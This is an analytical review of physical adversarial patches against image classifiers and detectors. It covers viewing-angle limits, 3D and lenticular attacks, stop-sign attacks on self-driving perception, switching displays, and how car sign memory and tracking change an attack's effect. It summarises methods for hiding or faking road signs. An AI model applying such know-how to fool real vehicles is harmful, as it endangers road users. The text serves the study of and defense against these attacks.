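The last angle is converted from a transition tilt of 36 and does not describe a realistic photograph. Two views at about 80° from perpendicular directions, each squeezing the surface by a factor of 6, have the same transition tilt. *The heat equation for ever*, by Morel and Yu, shows 120 correct matches and four wrong ones for a pair of images with a tilt of about that size. They write that programs can now recognise a solid object from any angle and distance, "up to limits that only depend on resolution".

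This is a strong claim, and it concerns matching one particular object to a photograph of it, which is easier than recognizing any object of a certain kind. But in the table, SIFT and MSER fail at angles more than 20 degrees apart on the same squeezed images, so the angle of failure can depend far more on the program than on the projection.

Engineers can also change how much tilt a classifier tolerates, for instance by training it on more oblique photographs. A classifier that recognised real objects better from the side might also be fooled by a patch at steeper angles, in which case the cutoff near 60° would partly reflect a shortcoming of ResNet-50. No experiment has tested this yet.

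### Objects that are not flat

The argument for a cutoff applies only to flat surfaces. A cylinder with a pattern all the way round has the same width from every side, and part of the pattern always faces the camera. The 3D-printed turtle that Athalye and colleagues presented in 2017 was an early example of a 3D attack. A classifier labeled it a rifle in most photographs taken from many angles. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) gives a rule of thumb from the literature that flat attacks usually work only within about 50° of the front, while 3D ones can cover the full circle.

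Such comparisons often mix different attacks, models and training methods. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by optimising a flat patch and a mustard bottle in the same way, against the same robot. The table shows how often each object drew the robot towards itself in 500 runs per setting. The fourth column divides the patch's success rate by the bottle's, and the last gives the cosine of the angle at the middle of each band.

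| Viewing angle | Flat patch | 3D object | Patch relative to object | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 94% | 100% |
| 10–20° | 61.4% | 74.0% | 83% | 97% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 88% | 91% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64.0% | 73% | 82% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 52% | 71% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.0% | 53% | 57% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 38% | 42% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 31% | 17% |

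The 3D object did better than the flat patch at every angle, and beyond 60° it succeeded more than twice as often. But its success rate also fell by more than half as the angle increased, even though its apparent size changes much less than the patch's. Something besides foreshortening must make steep starts harder for the attacker, such as the layout of the table or the movement the robot has to make.

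Dividing by the 3D object's success crudely removes those other difficulties. The resulting ratio falls very roughly with the cosine of the viewing angle and has no sudden drop at 60°. The agreement may be partly luck, since the robot moves. Still, one would expect a smooth decline if each further loss of the pattern made the attack a little weaker.

The 3D attack also worked on a real robot, where printed cubes and cylinders drew the gripper towards themselves in 50% to 73% of trials, with 30 trials for each shape in each of two settings. The paper does not break these results down by angle or compare them with results for a flat patch.

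### Flat prints that change with angle

A flat, fixed sheet can also show different patterns from different angles. Lenticular prints, such as postcards whose picture changes when you tilt them, do this with tiny lenses that send different images in different directions. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) tested three lenticular prints that switched between ordinary traffic signs. They photographed the prints with a phone from 1.9 metres away, at angles of 8°, 25° and 33°. In every photograph, the recognition program correctly named the sign visible from that position, with a confidence of 1.0. For example, it classified one print as "Speed limit 60" at 8° and as "No passing" at the other two angles.

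A sheet without electronics can show different pictures from different angles. One danger is that a driver and a car's camera, at different heights, might see different signs, though none of the individual pictures is adversarial. An ordinary patch has to use one compromise pattern for all angles because it is printed in ordinary ink, not because it is flat.

Lenticular prints still appear narrower as they turn, so the argument that every flat sheet fails before 90° applies to them too. The demonstration stopped at 33°, where a sheet still appears 84% as wide as it does head-on. It is unknown whether such a print could carry a working adversarial pattern at 70°, and the lenses would probably remove some of the pattern's detail.

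### Experiments that would decide

The evidence leaves three plausible causes for the collapse: too few pixels, squeezed proportions, and the smaller share of the picture that the patch covers. Three simulations that need fairly little compute would help tell them apart. The predictions below assume that there is only one cause and that the cutoff starts at 70°.

| Experiment | If too few pixels are the cause | If squeezed proportions are the cause | If reduced coverage is the cause |
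|---|---|---|---|
| Double the image resolution, with a network built for it | Cutoff moves to about 80° | Cutoff stays near 70° | Cutoff stays near 70° |
| Test a face-on patch at a distance of 12 | Patch fails | Patch works | Patch fails |
| Optimise a patch for 70° only | Patch fails | Patch works | Patch fails |

The figure of 80° assumes that the cutoff depends on the patch's width in pixels. If it depends on area instead, doubling the resolution should move the cutoff to about 85°. Varying the patch's size as well would help separate the effects of pixels and coverage, because a larger patch increases both, while a sharper image increases only pixels. A network built for larger images would also differ in other ways, so the comparison would need several networks of each kind.

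Optimising a patch for 70° alone is also the most direct test of whether training can move the cutoff. If even one pattern worked reliably at that angle in the original set-up, it would refute the claim that none can. A failure would be less conclusive, since a better search might still find such a pattern, but repeated failures with long optimisation and many random starts would make the claim much more believable.

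Training over ±85° would answer the more practical question of whether one patch can cover both steep and frontal views. The experiment should sample steep angles more often than uniform sampling would. It should also report results separately for each angle, because a loss at 0° could cancel a gain at 75° in an average. The assumed patch is only five pixels wide at 85°, so failure there would not be surprising.

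These experiments need repeating on several models, with an ordinary picture of the target object tested alongside each patch. If the picture and the patch fail at the same angle across models, the cutoff comes from how the models recognise tilted objects in general. If a model still recognises the picture at 75° but the patch stops working at 65°, adversarial patterns must have a weakness of their own.

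## Static and changing patches seen by a moving camera

A car approaching a sign photographs it from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this largely protects self-driving cars. They expected a printed adversarial pattern to work only over a small range of distances, so a majority vote over recent frames would still identify the sign correctly. They ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

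### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs to hide the signs from the detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre away, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alterations made almost no difference. The second comparison is less clear because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, but if the alterations had reduced detection by the same proportion as at half a metre, it should have found only about 13% of the altered signs.

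They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO clearly mislabelled an altered sign in only one case, as a sports ball for two frames. In the lab, it labelled one print a "toilet" from a single angle at about 20 cm and a stop sign from every other angle.

Lu and colleagues' test was reasonable for the attacks available at the time, but it couldn't show what other attacks could do, because they had optimised each alteration for a single picture without varying its scale or angle.

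Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*. Enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% made the classifier recognise the cat again. But when Athalye optimised the picture over random scales, rotations and shifts, it kept fooling the classifier under all of them. This method was an early form of EoT.

In the next reply, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They filmed the sign from a car, starting about 76 metres away, and tested every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames with the stickers and in all of the frames with a printed poster covering the whole sign. The stickers also worked in a still photograph taken from 1.5 metres away at 60°.

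Eykholt and colleagues cropped every frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture. This removes much of the difficulty of distance, because the sign takes up the same share of the classifier's input from near and far. A detector has to find the sign in the full frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data shared by Eykholt and colleagues and reported that ordinary detectors still recognised the stickered signs.

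Two months later, three of the four researchers who made the original argument built signs that did fool a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, optimised a pattern over frames from many videos and printed it across a whole stop sign. In a drive past trees, the detector Faster R-CNN found their most heavily altered sign in only 1 of 35 frames, but found an ordinary sign nearby in 29 of 35. In a second drive, with the sky as the background, it missed the altered sign at far and medium distances but found it in 22 of 24 near frames. The second drive is poor evidence that the pattern works, because the detector also missed the ordinary sign in nearly all the far and medium frames.

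A pattern that covered the whole sign could work for most of the camera's approach, at least in one setting. Patterns confined to part of the sign mostly failed. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended the sticker method to detectors, using stickers and posters to hide stop signs at varying distances and angles.

### Two signs beside a road

How long a camera stays within a patch's working range of angles depends largely on which way the patch faces. Suppose a car passes three metres to the side of a patch, with its camera at the same height. When the car still has $x$ metres to go, the viewing angle, measured from face-on, is

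$$\arctan\frac{3}{x}\ \text{for a sign facing traffic}, \qquad \arctan\frac{x}{3}\ \text{for a poster parallel to the road}.$$

| Distance still to go | Distance from camera to patch | Angle to sign facing traffic | Angle to poster parallel to road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 50.1 m | 3° | 87° |
| 20 m | 20.2 m | 9° | 81° |
| 10 m | 10.4 m | 17° | 73° |
| 5.2 m | 6.0 m | 30° | 60° |
| 3 m | 4.2 m | 45° | 45° |
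| 1.7 m | 3.5 m | 60° | 30° |

The sign facing traffic is viewed at more than 60° only in the last 1.7 metres before the car passes it, which a car at 50 km/h covers in an eighth of a second. A forward-facing camera with a 60° field of view never records those angles, because the sign leaves the frame 5.2 metres before the car passes it. The camera also records no foreshortening, since the sign stays parallel to the image plane.

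Distance therefore limits this attack long before angle does. From 50 metres, a 76 cm stop sign is about 25 pixels wide in an image 1,920 pixels wide, and about three pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A patch that has to produce a chosen answer may not work until the car is much closer. A patch meant to hide a sign may instead fail at close range, because the detector recognises the sign more easily as it gets larger in the image. Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that nearby signs were the hardest to hide.

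The viewing angle is within 60° only for the 5.2 metres on either side of the car's closest point to the poster. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 10.4 metres in about 0.75 seconds. If the patch works up to 70°, that time rises to 1.2 seconds.

Even these times assume that the camera keeps pointing at the poster. If a forward-facing camera has a 60° field of view, the poster leaves the frame just as the viewing angle falls to 60°. With a 120° lens, the poster stays in view until the camera is 1.7 metres from the nearest point, so it is visible at angles below 60° for a quarter of a second. A poster parallel to the road is therefore a poor way to attack a forward-facing car camera. A delivery robot passing at 5 km/h with its camera turned towards the poster would view it at angles below 60° for 7.5 seconds.

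Both calculations assume a straight road. Eykholt and colleagues note that the angle to a sign also changes when a car turns, changes lanes or follows a bend.

In Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed street scenes, a patch's effect depended on which way the camera moved. This suggests that a patch's working range on real roads is asymmetric, which makes sense for a sign that cars approach from one direction and that appears to one side of the camera's image.

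The working range also differed between the two detectors Yuan and Zhang attacked, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, even with the same scenes and camera movements. They suggest that YOLOv8 relies more on texture near the sign, while RT-DETR uses more of the surrounding scene, but they did not test this explanation. Because the ranges differed, a patch's range against one detector is a poor guide to its range against another.

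### Switching patterns with distance

In a 2023 simulation, Drenkow and colleagues tested how much an attacker would gain from a display that changes its pattern as the camera approaches. They divided distances of 2 to 20 units into 4, 8 or 12 equal intervals and optimised a separate pattern for each. A static patch's apparent side length changes tenfold over the full range, but by only 8% within the farthest of 12 intervals.

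Both experiments tested attacks on ResNet-50 with 15 target classes. The first used ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the second used only photographs of street signs and shrank the background along with the patch. The last column of the table shows the results for ordinary photographs with a penalty added for being noticed, explained below.

| Number of patterns | Mean success, ordinary photographs | Mean success, street signs | Ordinary photographs, with a 5% chance of notice at each change |
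|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (static) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

Switching patterns helped on average, but the static patch alone achieved most of the success. Part of the gain may come from extra training, since the description suggests that each of the 12 patterns had the full 1,600 training batches, which would give the set 12 times as many as the static patch.

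Changing the pattern lowered success for some target classes. With street signs, success for "mop" fell from 0.83 with one pattern to 0.66 with 12. A changing patch should be able to match a static one, because the display could show the static pattern in every interval. Drenkow and colleagues suspect that the optimisation sometimes got stuck on a poor pattern, which would also explain why success dipped sharply in some intervals.

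Another success score gives more weight to distant views, since an early mistake leaves a car less time to brake. With 12 patterns, this score rose from 0.26 to 0.34 on ordinary photographs. The scores are lower because the patches worked best at close range.

Yaw stayed at zero throughout, so the experiment shows nothing about whether switching can move the cutoff near 60° or 70°.

A changing display is also easier to notice. Drenkow and colleagues consider a defender who watches for sudden changes and becomes more cautious after spotting one. If the mean success is $P_A$, the display shows $N$ patterns and the defender notices each change with probability $q$, the attacker's chance of succeeding unnoticed is

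$$P_A\,(1-q)^{N-1}.$$

Twelve patterns require 11 changes. If the defender notices each change with probability $q = 0.05$, the result is $0.51 \times 0.95^{11} \approx 0.29$, below the static patch's 0.40. The 12 patterns do better than the static patch only if the defender notices fewer than about 2.2% of changes.

The formula assumes that the defender notices each change independently and never notices a static patch. It also doesn't count successes that happened before the defender noticed anything, which underestimates the attack if an early mistake has already affected the car. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a busy street with moving people and changing light could also hide the switching. Still, the calculation shows that even a rather unreliable change detector could remove the modest benefit of switching.

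### Screens on a parked car

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to the side and back of a car in an underground car park and moved a camera around it at a distance of four metres. The screens showed patterns meant to stop YOLOv2 from labelling the car as a car, and the researchers switched the patterns by hand according to the camera's position.

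The highest success rate, 90% of video frames, came from filming the left side of the car with a pattern that never changed. Switching between two patterns on that side gave at most 12%. At the back of the car, over a 45° range, the best result was 74% with one pattern, 81% with two, 64% with three and 52% with four. Each of these four figures is the best of three training objectives, so the gain of seven percentage points from adding a second pattern could partly be luck.

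Adding a second screen made a much bigger difference. With static patterns, the success rate rose from 43% with one screen on the back of the car to 74% with another on the side. When the camera sees one screen at a steep angle, the other can face it more directly. Other 3D attacks share this advantage.

The final test covered a full 90° around the car and used the most successful patterns from the earlier tests. YOLOv2 failed to report a car in 80% of frames. This figure includes frames in which it labeled the car a bus or truck. With patterns trained to prevent those labels as well, YOLOv2 reported no car, bus or truck in 72% of frames.

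### What switching can and cannot relax

A patch that can change its pattern does not need to compromise between different views. A display could rotate its pattern to compensate for roll, keeping it upright in the camera's image, and show coarse shapes to a distant camera and finer ones to a near camera. It could also stretch the pattern to suit each yaw angle, whereas a printed pattern can be stretched to suit only one.

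But changing the pattern cannot give the patch more pixels or a larger share of the picture. The 55-pixel patch from the earlier calculations is only ten pixels wide at 80° of yaw, whatever it shows. Switching patterns should move the cutoff if it comes from a compromise between steep and frontal views. If the cause is too few pixels or too little coverage, the attacker needs a larger screen, a closer one or another facing a different way.

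A display that adjusts its image to the camera's position also has two problems that a static patch avoids. It has to locate the camera, and if several cars approach at once, it can suit only one of their positions at a time.

*SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a case between static and changing patches, a static patch that causes different errors under different conditions, such as when a certain light shines on it. An attacker can turn an attack on or change its goal without replacing the print. The light doesn't help at steep angles, because it doesn't change the patch's shape in the image.

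### When one second is enough

A patch that works only over a narrow range can still be dangerous, depending on how the car combines results from successive frames. Suppose the roadside poster succeeds in every frame for 0.75 seconds and the camera takes 20 frames per second. The attack would then succeed in 15 frames, which is enough to decide a majority vote over one second but not over two. The stickers that succeeded in 84.8% of frames along a whole approach would probably be enough in both cases.

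Some commercial cars store a detected sign in memory instead of voting. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four recent car models, and three kept a sign in memory until the car had passed its position. Detecting a sign for one second was enough to keep it in memory a minute later.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. Divide the approach into $m$ periods, each just long enough for the car to remember a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in period $j$. If the periods are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

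$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If an attack succeeds independently 50% of the time in each of five periods, it has only a 3% chance of hiding a sign in all five but a 97% chance of creating a false sign in at least one. An attack that always works in one period and never in the others cannot hide a sign throughout, but it always creates a false one. A narrow working range therefore protects against hidden signs far more than against false ones.

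The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to printed attacks on detectors whose weights they had. One sticker attack hid a stop sign in almost every frame at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average over the whole approach was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% after the researchers accounted for memory.

Assuming that frames are independent makes hiding a sign look harder than it is, because the attack tends to succeed or fail on frames of the same sign together. But if the car remembers a sign after one correct frame, this attack could hide it on at most 10% of approaches, however strongly the frames were correlated.

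For another attack method, the calculation gave 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for creating one when the attacker had the model's weights. Against models whose weights the attacker did not have, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%.

The tests on real cars covered only hiding. The researchers tested 30 combinations of three published methods, two models for designing the patterns, two kinds of sign and the four cars. In 28, the car displayed the sign correctly on all three drives. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack succeeded every time.

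Memory alone can't explain this pattern. The car that the attacks fooled had a memory for signs, while the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. The attackers' lack of access to the cars' software probably mattered more in those cases. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, which may have made signs harder to hide, because a 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h.

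### Following objects from frame to frame

A driving system usually links its detections of people and other cars over time, which is called tracking. A short gap in detection may do little harm if the tracker fills it in, but it can make the tracker lose an object and treat it as new when it reappears. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) describes attacks that break up an object's track or create false tracks, and argues that researchers should therefore measure how attacks affect the tracker's output as well as single frames.

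Attacks can also target a tracker's memory, the information it carries from one frame to the next. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) used simulated physical attacks to corrupt this memory. The attacks were more effective in crowded scenes, where people often block one another and the tracker depends more on memory. A patch that works in only a few frames could therefore cause errors that last after it stops working.

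Attackers can also optimise a patch for the whole encounter between a car and a pedestrian. *MotionPatch* (2026) trains patches along pedestrians' paths in reconstructed driving scenes and penalises moments when the detector briefly finds the person again. An average success rate can obscure these moments, even though one could be enough for a car to detect the pedestrian and brake. The method reached a success rate of 84.95% against YOLOv5s when the attacker had full access to the model.

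*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether hiding a stop sign with an adversarial pattern adds much danger, since anyone can put a bag over the sign or knock it down with far less expertise. Wind sometimes blows signs down too, so self-driving cars already need to handle missing signs safely. An adversarial sticker has one advantage for the attacker, because people may mistake it for graffiti and leave it there, as Eykholt and colleagues intended. But a car that can handle a missing stop sign should also handle one hidden by a sticker. A false sign needs a separate safeguard, such as checking it against a map.
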